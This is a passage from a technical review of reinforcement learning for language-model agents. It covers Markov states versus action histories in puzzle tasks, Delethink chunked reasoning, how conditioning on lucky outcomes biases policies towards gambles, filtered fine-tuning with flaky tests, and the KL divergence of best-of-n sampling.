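### The combination lock

Their simplest example is a lock with ten states in a row and two possible actions. In each state, one action moves the agent to the next state and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point on every step until it reaches the goal, so it has to learn the ten correct actions.

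Yuan and Xie trained two small neural networks on this task with deep Q-learning, which learns a Q-function from experience. The network given the current state learned the sequence within 30,000 steps, while the one given the list of its past actions still could not reach the goal after 800,000.

The list contains enough information to work out the current state. The lock has ten states, and an agent that makes no mistakes meets only ten different lists. Mistakes make the task harder because they raise the number of possible lists of up to nine actions to 1,023. If the agent chooses wrongly at step 4, for example, it returns to the start and should repeat the first correct action, but its input is now a list of four actions that it may never have met before. The state-based network gets the same input as it did at the beginning, so it can reuse what it has learned.

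### Three puzzles and three inputs

The main experiments use three puzzles. Sudoku is a nine-by-nine number grid. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get a box permanently stuck in a corner. Futoshiki is a five-by-five number grid with inequality signs between some cells. In all three, the current board determines everything that can still happen, so it is a Markov state.

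Yuan and Xie trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B, separately on each puzzle. A short round of supervised training taught them the format. They then trained with GRPO, earning a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. At each step, the model had to output its next move and nothing else. Its input was one of the following:

- **Past actions only**: the starting board and the list of moves so far.
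- **Current state only**: the current board.
- **States plus actions**: every board so far and every move.

The real environment supplied the boards during training. In the tests, a separate 3-billion-parameter model predicted each new board from the previous one and the move. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the puzzle, over 128 attempts at each problem. The figures in brackets are for harder puzzles than those used in training, with more blanks or longer solutions:

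| Model and puzzle | Past actions only | Current state only | States plus actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 93.5 (69.2) | 97.1 (77.8) | 91.1 (71.2) |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 2.3 (0.0) | 76.1 (31.6) | 57.4 (30.2) |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.1 (0.0) | 75.0 (42.6) | 44.4 (16.9) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.0 (0.0) | 86.0 (56.4) | 83.0 (57.1) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 1.0 (0.0) | 89.7 (66.9) | 43.6 (20.4) |
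| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 61.3 (24.9) | 79.8 (28.3) | 67.4 (25.2) |

Unlike the past-actions model, the current-state model is given the board and no history. The states-plus-actions model is given both boards and past actions, so it separates the effects of these two changes. On puzzles of the training difficulty, adding the boards to the past actions raised the success rate by 38 points on average, and then removing the history raised it by another 19. The split varied widely, however. For Qwen2.5-3B on Sudoku, nearly all of the gain came from adding the boards, while on Sokoban slightly more than half came from removing the history.

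Yuan and Xie argue that a model does worse when given the history as well as the current board because the history is redundant and gives the model accidental patterns to learn. They also tested which inputs the Qwen3-4B model trained on states plus actions was using. It solved almost nothing when they hid the current board. When they showed it only the current board, its success rate fell from 89.1% to 39.2% on Sudoku and from 44.2% to 26.6% on Futoshiki. They conclude that it relied mainly on the current state. However, its success rate on Sokoban fell from 58.2% to 3.1% in the same test, which fits this conclusion badly. Either the model needed the history, or it could not cope with an input format it had not trained on.

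The claim about a capability ceiling is based on a different measure, the share of puzzles that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. With past actions only, reinforcement learning lowered this share for Qwen3-4B from 22% to 4% on Sokoban and raised it from 5% to 7% on Futoshiki. With the current board, the share rose from 28% to 81% on Sokoban and from 11% to 85% on Futoshiki. This means that the model solved at least 74% of the Futoshiki test puzzles after reinforcement learning but not in 128 attempts before it. Sudoku had no room for such a gain because the current-state models already solved at least 99% of the puzzles at least once.

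### Training with the true advantages

A model can fail at these puzzles because it never tries the right moves, because it cannot tell which moves earned the reward, or because it does not generalize from one position to another. Yuan and Xie tried to isolate the last cause by replacing GRPO's estimates with the true advantage of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In Sudoku and Futoshiki, this advantage is 0 if the puzzle is still solvable after the move and −1 otherwise. For Sokoban, they computed it by searching through future positions. They also skipped the supervised training and used easier Sokoban puzzles, with solutions of two to four steps.

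| Model and puzzle | Past actions only | Current state only | States plus actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 90.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, easy Sokoban | 18.2 | 33.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 54.8 | 64.8 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 28.9 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, easy Sokoban | 0.2 | 94.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 44.1 | 54.2 | 51.9 |

The current-state models still beat the past-actions models in every row, which supports the explanation that they generalize better. A current-state model gets the same input from any two lists of moves that lead to the same board, whereas a past-actions model has to learn that the lists are equivalent.

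Most of the original gap on Futoshiki probably came from the difficulty of learning from a single final reward. Between the two experiments, Qwen3-4B given only past actions rose from 0.1% to 54.8%, and its gap to the model given the current state shrank from 75 points to 10. The comparison is rough because the experiments also differ in whether supervised training came first.

### Covering histories and covering states

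Yuan and Xie support the experiments with two bounds on how far the best policy $\pi_t$ found during training can fall short of an optimal policy $\pi^*$. They assume that transitions are certain and that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. For a policy that acts on its past actions,

$$J(\pi^*) - \max_t J(\pi_t) \le H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\sqrt{C_{\text{hist}}}\;\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$$

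and for one that acts on states predicted by a transition model,

$$J(\pi^*) - \max_t J(\pi_t) \le H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\sqrt{C_{\text{state}}}\;\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + 2H^3\varepsilon_P$$

Here $J$ is the expected return and $H$ is the number of steps. $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimizer's own error, $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the typical error in the estimated advantages, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the probability that the transition model predicts the wrong next state.

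The two coverage terms make the difference. A learner estimates advantages well in situations it often reaches, but the estimates also have to be right in the situations that the optimal policy reaches. Coverage measures the mismatch:

$$C_{\text{hist}} = \max_{t,h}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\left[\left(\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s_1, a_1, \dots, a_h)}{d^{\pi_t}(s_1, a_1, \dots, a_h)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $d$ is the probability that a policy starts in that state and takes exactly those actions. $C_{\text{state}}$ has the same form, with the probability of being in state $s_h$ at step $h$ and taking action $a_h$.

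Suppose a learner fills six blanks in a Sudoku with correct digits but picks the cells in random order, while an optimal policy fills them from top to bottom. The learner produces the optimal policy's exact list of moves once in 720 attempts on average, so $C_{\text{hist}}$ is 720. Many orders lead to the same board, so $C_{\text{state}}$ is only 60. With ten blanks, $C_{\text{hist}}$ is about 3.6 million and $C_{\text{state}}$ is 1,260. In general, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon, while the number of states may not.

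Replacing the full history with a predicted state adds an error term of $2H^3\varepsilon_P$. The chance that the predicted state is wrong by any given step is at most $H\varepsilon_P$, a wrong state can distort the advantage by up to $2H$, and these errors add up over $H$ steps. To keep this term below a tenth of the largest possible return, the transition model may err at most once in 2,000 predictions for a 10-step task and once in 200,000 for a 100-step task. This accuracy is easier to achieve when predicting the state of a puzzle board than that of a website.

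Yuan and Xie also use the combination lock to illustrate these bounds, but the two coverage terms are equal in that example. Only one sequence of actions reaches the tenth state at step 10, so any policy is as likely to produce that sequence as to reach the state. The state-based network must have done better for the other reason, which is that after a reset it could reuse what it had already learned.

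Both formulas are upper bounds, so a large $C_{\text{hist}}$ means only that the proof gives no useful guarantee. A network that detects when two lists of moves lead to the same board can do much better than the bound, as Qwen3-4B did on Sudoku when given only past actions.

### The cost of exploring beyond the base model

A related result is a lower bound, which limits what any algorithm of a certain kind can do. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study single responses with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. They define the coverage coefficient as the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any response:

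$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An algorithm that learns by sampling from the models must, in the worst case, draw a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\min\{C_{\text{cov}},\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This holds even for a very simple class of policies. Suppose the base model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, a correct proof earns a reward of 1, and $\beta = 0.05$. The optimal policy writes the proof 99.8% of the time, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about a million, and so is the number of samples required. The bound concerns computation. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm can manage with far fewer scored responses if it chooses carefully which ones to have scored.

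Yuan and Xie see $C_{\text{cov}}$ and $C_{\text{hist}}$ as measures of the same difficulty and argue that compact states avoid it, because a policy then only has to cover states. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because their theorem takes the coverage and the accuracy of the advantages as given and leaves out the number of samples needed to achieve them.

Exploring token by token can also reduce the computation required. Foster and colleagues prove that, under extra assumptions about the value function, an algorithm that explores this way needs good coverage only of each token. If a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, the coverage coefficient is about a million for the whole sequence but 2 for each step. The algorithm must return to earlier points in the text, which is easy when the state is the text itself.

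### Delethink

The puzzle experiments need a state that somebody has defined in advance. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, let the model write its own. Their method, Delethink, divides a long chain of reasoning into chunks of fixed size:

1. The model reasons about the question as usual until it has produced 8,000 tokens.
2. The system clears the context. It puts back the question, the first 100 tokens of the reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 tokens.
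3. The model continues for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the system clears the context again.
4. This repeats until the model finishes or has used five chunks, which allows 24,000 tokens of reasoning in total.

A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, and GRPO credits every chunk equally. A chunk that ends without the information needed later tends to lead to failure, so training encourages the model to write that information near the end of each chunk.

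Aghajohari and colleagues trained R1-Distill, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 40,000 maths problems. According to *More Affordable Reasoning*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Delethink reached 31% accuracy on AIME 2025, a US maths competition, slightly above the same training with the full history. The conference version of the paper, *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026), describes the two as performing equally. Both versions of the paper report that Delethink scored 5.5 points higher than training with a limit of 8,000 tokens, so the model does benefit from reasoning it can no longer see. After 150 more training steps with a limit of 96,000 tokens, the model reached 49% on AIME 2024, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens.

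The main benefit is lower cost. In a standard language model, each new token attends to all the tokens before it, so the attention cost of $N$ tokens grows with $N^2$. With chunks of size $C$ and half of each chunk carried over, it grows with $2NC$. The first four rows below are measurements with a limit of 24,000 tokens, and the last is an estimate for much longer reasoning:

| | Full history | Delethink |
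|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated per second and GPU | 6,000 | 8,500 |
| Generating the responses for one training step | 170 s | 130 s |
| Updating the weights | 70 s | 80 s |
| Whole training step | 248.5 s | 215 s |
| Training with about 96,000 tokens per response | 27 GPU-months | 7 GPU-months |

Delethink also used 70% less memory for the context. Its weight update is slower because the model processes the carried-over tokens twice. Below about 30,000 tokens, this extra processing outweighs the saving in attention, so Delethink needs slightly more arithmetic in total.

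Delethink also works without training, so it is less clear how much the model learns from training about writing a state. On AIME 2024, Delethink raised the accuracy of untrained R1-Distill models from 29.3% to 37.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 54.4% to 64.1% at 7 billion and from 68.9% to 71.8% at 14 billion. Some of this gain probably comes from longer reasoning, because the smallest model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens with Delethink but levelled off at about 32,000 with its full history. Carrying over 1,000 tokens instead of 7,000 made almost no difference to these models, but it worsened the performance of a larger Qwen3 model.

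Aghajohari and colleagues looked for a task on which Delethink would fail and chose crosswords, where the solver has to keep every word found so far. On seven-by-seven grids, the Qwen3 model did about as well with Delethink as with its full history, but it did worse on fourteen-by-fourteen grids, where the filled grid may not fit into the carryover. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) found that its own method beat untrained Delethink at every token budget with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It suggests that on hard problems, a short carryover is often not enough to restart stalled reasoning.

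### Reasoning aloud and unknown states

Yuan and Xie did not let their models reason before a move. When they allowed it, Qwen3-4B worked out future boards in its reasoning and solved the puzzle as a whole, which would have made the comparison less clear. The restriction avoids this problem but also favours compact states. A model given only past actions had to reconstruct the board without writing anything down. This is fairly easy in Sudoku, where each move names a cell and a digit, but much harder in Sokoban, where the moves are directions and the model must track the player and every box. A model that reasons aloud can write out the current board whenever it needs it, and so keep a compact state within its full history.

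Results from supervised training alone help to separate these difficulties. Yuan and Xie trained the models on 18,000 to 32,000 examples per puzzle. Seeing the board still made a large difference on Sokoban, where Qwen3-4B solved 2.2% of puzzles with past actions only and 56.2% with the current state. On Futoshiki, however, the same model solved 57.9% with past actions only, compared with 0.1% after a shorter supervised phase followed by reinforcement learning. The model could therefore represent a good Futoshiki policy using the full history, but reinforcement learning failed to find one.

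Dropping the history once the board was visible brought little benefit under supervised training. The current-state models beat the models given states plus actions in four of six comparisons and scored 1.4 points higher on average across all six. This fits Yuan and Xie's theory, since a learner that copies given solutions does not have to explore. It also limits the recommendation to discard the history, because the benefit depends on how the model learns.

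Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, tested compact states on models that reason aloud and receive no boards from outside. After every 4,096 tokens, a second model summarizes the reasoning, and the first continues from the summary and the last few tokens. Training rewards the summarizer when the first model predicts nearly the same next tokens from the summary as from the full text. The aim is an approximately Markov state. The first model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, gets no training. The table shows the percentage of puzzles it solved with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning:

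| | Full history | Untrained summaries | Delethink | Trained summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 37.5 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| Futoshiki | 45.2 | 34.2 | 45.9 | 46.1 |

Trained summaries scored 4.1 and 0.9 points higher than the full history, compared with gains of about 75 points in the earlier experiments. The figures are not directly comparable because the two studies differ in puzzle difficulty and in what they trained, but they suggest that supplying a state helps much less once a model can write its own. Delethink did worse on Sokoban because the carryover often lost facts from early in the reasoning, such as the goal positions.

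Cao and Xie also found that a long history can itself lower a model's accuracy, which is a reason to shorten it apart from exploration. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model solve 64 unrelated multiplications in a row. With its full history, the model got 46.9% right, and its accuracy fell to almost zero by the end. Keeping only the last 256 tokens at each reset raised the total to 74.0%, and trained summaries raised it to 82.2%. The model learned nothing during the test, so coverage cannot explain the difference.

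The remaining difficulty is that most tasks, unlike puzzles, do not come with a complete state that a program can compute. Yuan and Xie suggest using the current code and its latest test output as the state for programming, the lemmas proved so far for mathematics, and the latest draft for editing. They also warn that a summary is not automatically a Markov state. It is hard to check whether a summary of a conversation keeps everything that matters, and in some tasks the state must record the agent's own past actions. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) searched for programs that compute a short state for agents doing text-based household tasks and science experiments. These states often preserved the agents' performance with far fewer input tokens, but how much the programs could leave out varied considerably across types of task.

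## Whether success came from good decisions or from luck

Many alignment methods learn from whichever attempts turned out best. This is sound for text, because the same tokens always produce the same response. If the environment responds randomly, some of the best results come from luck, and a policy trained on them can learn to take gambles that lose on average.

A task with a single decision shows the problem. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A gamble gives 3 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.9. The reference policy picks each action half the time and averages 0.95, while always choosing the safe action would give 1.

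### Control and conditioning

The obvious way to extend the formula for the best single-response policy to long tasks is to reweight whole trajectories by their return $R(\tau)$:

$$p^*(\tau) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the example has three possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Reference probability | Weight | Reweighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, pays 1 | 50% | 2.72 | 29% |
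| Gamble, pays 3 | 15% | 20.09 | 64% |
| Gamble, pays 0 | 35% | 1 | 7% |

The reweighted agent gambles 71% of the time and wins 90% of its gambles. A real policy can gamble that often, but it wins only 30% of those gambles, so it earns an average of 0.93, compared with 2.20 for the reweighted trajectories.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities and transition probabilities. When transitions are deterministic, reweighting trajectories can change only the action probabilities, so some policy produces exactly the reweighted distribution, and that policy is optimal. When transitions are random, reweighting also changes the transition probabilities, which the policy cannot control.

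Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats the reweighting as conditioning on success, where the probability that an attempt counts as a success grows exponentially with its return. Conditioning and control both maximize expected return minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference trajectories, but conditioning allows any distribution over trajectories, including those that no policy could produce in the real environment.

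This leads to two different recursions. For conditioning, define $\tilde V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{R/\beta} \mid s]$, where $R$ is the return still to come. Splitting this average into the next action and the state that follows gives

$$e^{\tilde V(s)/\beta} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{r(s,a)/\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{\tilde V(s')/\beta}\big]$$

Calling everything after $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in this sum $e^{\tilde Q(s,a)/\beta}$ and taking the logarithm, we get

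$$\tilde Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{\tilde V(s')/\beta}\big]$$

For control, the agent chooses an action and must accept whatever state follows. If the best achievable value of each next state is $V(s')$, the action is worth

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

$V$ then follows from $Q$ by the same formula as for text, which combines the actions. The two recursions differ only in how they combine next states.

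The gamble's value is 0.9 under control and $\ln(0.3\,e^3 + 0.7) \approx 1.91$ under conditioning, while the safe action's value is 1 under both. The correct policy therefore gambles 47.5% of the time, and the tilted policy gambles 71% of the time.

Levine calls the conditioning recursion risk-seeking, because one very good outcome can dominate the average even if the more likely outcomes are terrible. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) says the recursion assumes that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the effect optimism bias. All three correct it by keeping the transition probabilities at their true values while optimizing the policy.

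When outcomes vary little compared with $\beta$, the extra value is roughly their variance divided by $2\beta$. The gamble's variance is 1.89, so at $\beta = 1$ the estimate is 0.95, close to the true difference of 1.01. Weakening the KL penalty makes the problem worse. At $\beta = 0.1$, the correct policy gambles 27% of the time, while the tilted policy almost always gambles.

### Return-conditioned policies

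A return-conditioned policy takes a desired return as an extra input. It is trained with supervised learning to predict each action in a recorded trajectory from the state and the return that followed. At run time, the user sets the desired return to a high value. Decision Transformer, the best-known example, uses the same kind of network as a language model. In the gamble example, a policy given a desired return of 3 always gambles, because no other action ever returned 3, and its average return is 0.9.

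Paster, McIlraith and Ba show in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) that conditioning a policy on a more modest return can also fail. Their gambling environment has three actions, and the recorded data contains each equally often. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, but one of them pays 1 half the time and averages −2.5. Among the trajectories that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took this gamble. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 takes the two actions in those proportions and averages −0.17. More data does not help, because the policy has already learned the proportions correctly.

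They also tested two games. In Connect Four, the opponent neglects the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the recorded games come from a player who always plays there. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, the agent earns 1 for making a 128 tile. The table gives the best average return of each method, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is a method that learns cautious Q-values, and ESPER is the remedy that Paster and colleagues propose:

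| Task | Return-conditioned | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives two different maximums for the return-conditioned agent in Connect Four, 0.2 in its text and 0.8 elsewhere. ESPER scores higher than both. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames did not improve the return-conditioned agent.

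ESPER follows from a theorem about which goals such a policy can reliably reach. Suppose the policy conditions on some statistic $I(\tau)$ of the trajectory instead of its return. With unlimited data, it reliably achieves $I(\tau) = z$ if and only if

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, I(\tau) = z)$$

Learning that a trajectory met the goal must not help predict how the environment responded. The goal "The attempt paid 3" fails this test because it reveals that the gamble won, while "The agent gambled" passes because it describes only the agent's choice.

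ESPER learns a suitable statistic in three steps:

1. One network sorts trajectories into clusters while another tries to predict the next state from the history and the cluster. The first network learns to make the cluster useless for this prediction but useful for predicting the agent's actions.
2. A third network predicts the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy trains on these averages instead of the returns that individual trajectories happened to earn.

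In the gamble example, ideal clusters would label every safe attempt 1 and every gamble 0.9, including the gambles that won, so a policy asked for 1 would choose the safe option. Paster and colleagues warn that the method needs a reasonably good model of the environment and that its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings. A good model and well-chosen settings are both harder to get for a live website than for Connect Four.

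### When return conditioning works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a bound on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target. For a task of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, unlimited data and a target return $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f] - J(\pi) \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

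Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest probability that an action leads to anything other than its usual result. The policy that produced the data earns exactly the target return with probability at least $\alpha$ from every starting state. Each time the agent collects a reward, the target must also decrease by that amount.

If transitions and rewards are deterministic, $\varepsilon$ is zero. The policy is then optimal if the target is the best achievable return and the data contains trajectories that reach it. The starting state can still be random, so a model may receive a different prompt each time.

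A small amount of randomness can still greatly reduce a policy's return if the target return is rare. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, and another gives 1 with a 1% chance and otherwise 0. The second action's reward differs from its usual value of 0 only 1% of the time, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses the second action and gets an average reward of 0.01. Conditioning on 0.99 would fix this, but the user has to know that 0.99 is the right target.

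Return conditioning has limits even when transitions are deterministic. A return-conditioned policy generally cannot join the good first half of one trajectory to the good second half of another, which value-based methods can do. The best returns may also be so rare that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the horizon. However, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, construct deterministic tasks on which return conditioning needs only a small network of fixed size, while Q-learning needs a network that grows with the number of states. Return conditioning therefore has advantages when luck plays no part and the data includes expert attempts.

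### Fine-tuning on successful attempts

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes filtered fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successes or those of a stronger model, as a standard way to train language-model agents. For *Marathoner* (2026), the developers had Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three agent frameworks, with network access. They kept 40,820 successful trajectories and trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. When each trajectory is scored only once, the reward can't be used to tell which successes would happen again.

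Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that imitating the top fraction of trajectories has essentially the same guarantees as return conditioning, so it needs nearly certain transitions too. How much damage luck does depends on the filter. The table applies several filters to the gamble example:

| Attempts kept | Share that gambled | Average of kept attempts | Earnings of a policy that imitates them |
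|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Those that paid at least 1 | 23% | 1.46 | 0.98 |
| Best of every 16 | 93% | 2.85 | 0.91 |
| Those that paid 3 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.90 |

Training on the best of every 16 attempts makes the policy worse than the reference, even though the training data looks excellent. Each attempt has a 15% chance of being a winning gamble, so the chance that at least one of 16 is a winning gamble is $1 - 0.85^{16}$, or about 93%. Drawing more attempts for each one kept pushes this towards 100%. However, keeping every attempt with a reward of at least 1 improves the policy.

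Many agents receive a reward of only 0 or 1, and for them filtering is safer than the gamble example suggests. If the model imitates all successes, the formula for return conditioning becomes

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\Pr(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{\Pr(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

An action becomes more common only if it succeeds more often than the policy's average in that state. With enough data and accurate imitation, a round of filtering therefore cannot lower the success rate, even in a random environment.

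Imitating only the successful attempts may still leave many bad decisions in place. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a good action succeeds 99% of the time, but the original policy picks it only 1% of the time. The policy otherwise picks a bad action, which succeeds 1% of the time. Both actions produce equally many successes, so a policy that imitates those successes picks each action half the time. Its success rate rises from 2% to 50%, whereas always picking the good action would give 99%. If it then makes fresh attempts and imitates the new successes, it will pick the good action 99% of the time.

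A preference for gambles can return when scores have more than two levels and the filter keeps only the top results, such as the fastest solutions or the highest profits. Small samples are another problem, because one success on a task doesn't show how often the same decisions would have failed. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a partial safeguard for reasoning data, which is to sample four attempts at each question and favour questions where the retained attempts agree, to screen out lucky guesses. This guards against luck in the model's sampling but not in the environment.

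### Noisy tools, flaky tests and simulated users

Software tests sometimes give different results for the same code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, ran the known correct solution to each training task three times, with different random seeds and test orders. They discarded tasks whose results varied, which removed 6.8% of the candidates from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, two collections of programming tasks. In SWE-Gym, common causes of the variation included time-zone conversions and the order in which a program lists the items in a set.

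These figures may understate the problem. If a test wrongly fails the correct solution 10% of the time, three runs have only a 27% chance of exposing the fault. Running correct solutions reveals little about wrong ones that pass by chance. Rerunning cannot fix a test that consistently checks the wrong thing. *SWE-RM* (2025) warns that automated pipelines build most training tasks, and that the quality of their tests is unchecked.

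Sandbox crashes are another source of bad luck. *SWE-Master* (2026) excludes from the training loss attempts that failed because of container errors, on the grounds that the agent did not cause them. That is reasonable if true. But if an agent's memory-hungry commands make crashes more likely, excluding the crashes hides this effect and brings back the same optimism.

Wu and colleagues made tools fail at random while training their 3-billion-parameter travel-planning agent, then tested it without failures. Its success rate held up when at most 5% of calls failed during training, but dropped clearly at 10%. They attribute the drop to a shortage of successful attempts to learn from. At a 10% failure rate, an attempt with 20 tool calls has only a 12% chance of avoiding any failure. Every tool was equally likely to fail, so the experiment measures how noise weakens the training signal, not whether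 agents learn to take risks.

Deliberately adding noise during training can also help. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), gradually introducing ambiguous instructions and tool failures left scores on standard benchmarks about the same but greatly improved performance under noisy conditions. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) also reports better performance under noise, but reports that adding noise carelessly can destabilize training.

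Simulated users seem to cause fewer outright errors. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators checked 194 customer-service conversations and found four in which the simulated user made a mistake that could prevent even a correct agent from succeeding. *τ²-Bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark in the same series, found that error rates differ between domains. These rates don't measure all the randomness a simulated user adds, because a simulated user that makes no errors can still phrase a request in different ways.

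An agent's overall success rate can be stable across runs even when luck affects individual tasks, because that luck largely averages out. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that the overall success rates of two models had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points across complete runs. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on each of 400 tasks, the standard deviation of its score would still be only about 2.5 points. On individual tasks, *SaaS-Bench* (2026) found large differences between runs by the same model and attributes them to early choices that leave too few steps to recover. Those choices may come from the model's own sampling, so the differences may not all be due to luck in the environment.

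Luck can also come from hidden information. A database query may fail because of a record the agent could not see, even if the database is deterministic. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that an action that looks bad in hindsight may have been the best one given what the agent knew. It finds that most current methods assign credit by outcome without accounting for what the agent knew.

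### Averaging, value functions and a way to measure luck

Luck averages out for methods that use average returns. REINFORCE, for example, weights each action by its return, so over many attempts it favours a safe action with an average return of 1 over a gamble with an average return of 0.9. Random outcomes make its updates noisier but do not bias them towards gambles.

Averaging before choosing the best attempt is much less effective. Suppose the agent makes 16 attempts, repeats each action 10 times and keeps the attempt with the highest average. A gamble beats the safe action if it wins at least four times out of ten, which happens 35% of the time. About 95% of the kept attempts are still gambles, slightly more than without repetition, because the two actions differ little in value and picking the highest of 16 noisy averages again selects for luck. With 1,000 repetitions, the share of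 gambles falls to about 8%.

A learned value function pools results from many attempts, so one lucky gamble has little effect on its estimate. *DigiRL* (2024), which trains agents to operate Android phones, filters actions by their estimated advantage instead of filtering whole attempts by outcome. According to the paper, advantages computed from single runs vary widely because the devices behave unpredictably. *Digi-Q* (2025) learns a Q-function for the same kind of agent and trains the policy on the actions with the highest Q-values.

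Value functions remove the bias only if their estimates are accurate. CQL solved the gambling environment but scored below ESPER in both games, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods were often unstable.

Developers can also estimate a decision's value by returning to the same point and trying alternatives, as REFUEL does for conversations. Li, Wang and colleagues save up to four decision points in a programming attempt, try a different action at each and continue each new attempt to the end. They caution that a single pair of continuations does not establish an action's effect. In a small experiment with one training run, trying two alternatives per decision point instead of one raised the success rate by only 0.4 points, which suggests that noise was not the main limit on their carefully filtered tasks.

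None of these figures measures how much of the success that filtered fine-tuning trains on came from luck. To measure it, developers could repeat each successful attempt's exact actions in several fresh copies of the environment and record how often they succeed again. In a deterministic sandbox, every success would repeat. In the gamble example, the best-of-16 winners' average would fall from 2.85 to 0.91. If the environment's replies change so much that the old actions no longer make sense, the agent has to choose new ones from that point, and the result also reflects the randomness in those choices.

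To test whether luck affects training, researchers could train one model on a random sample of successful runs and another on the same number of successful runs that also succeeded in most replays. Both samples would need the same mix of tasks, since otherwise the second would contain more easy ones. Comparing the two models on new runs would show how much the lucky successes reduced performance.

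## Whether attempts can be repeated and discarded: best-of-n sampling for agents

Best-of-n sampling is harder to apply to a long task than to a single reply. All $n$ attempts must start from the same state of the environment, the losing attempts must leave no lasting effects, and the scorer must judge finished attempts that may contain hundreds of actions. If an agent edits a company's live database, for example, its second attempt starts from different data.

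Some researchers apply best-of-n to long tasks by selecting among complete attempts. Others select one action at each turn, or try out attempts in a simulator before executing anything.

### How far best-of-n moves from the reference policy

Best-of-n changes the distribution of outputs by an amount that depends only on $n$. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below a given one. For a single random output, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that all $n$ candidates fall below $u$ is $u^n$, so the best of them has density $n u^{n-1}$. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is

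$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 1.84 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. Ties between outputs lower the divergence, so in general the formula is an upper bound. The bound also holds for selectors that compare candidates without scoring them, because no rule can make a set of outputs more likely than a rule that picks a member of the set whenever one is among the candidates.

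### When more samples stop helping

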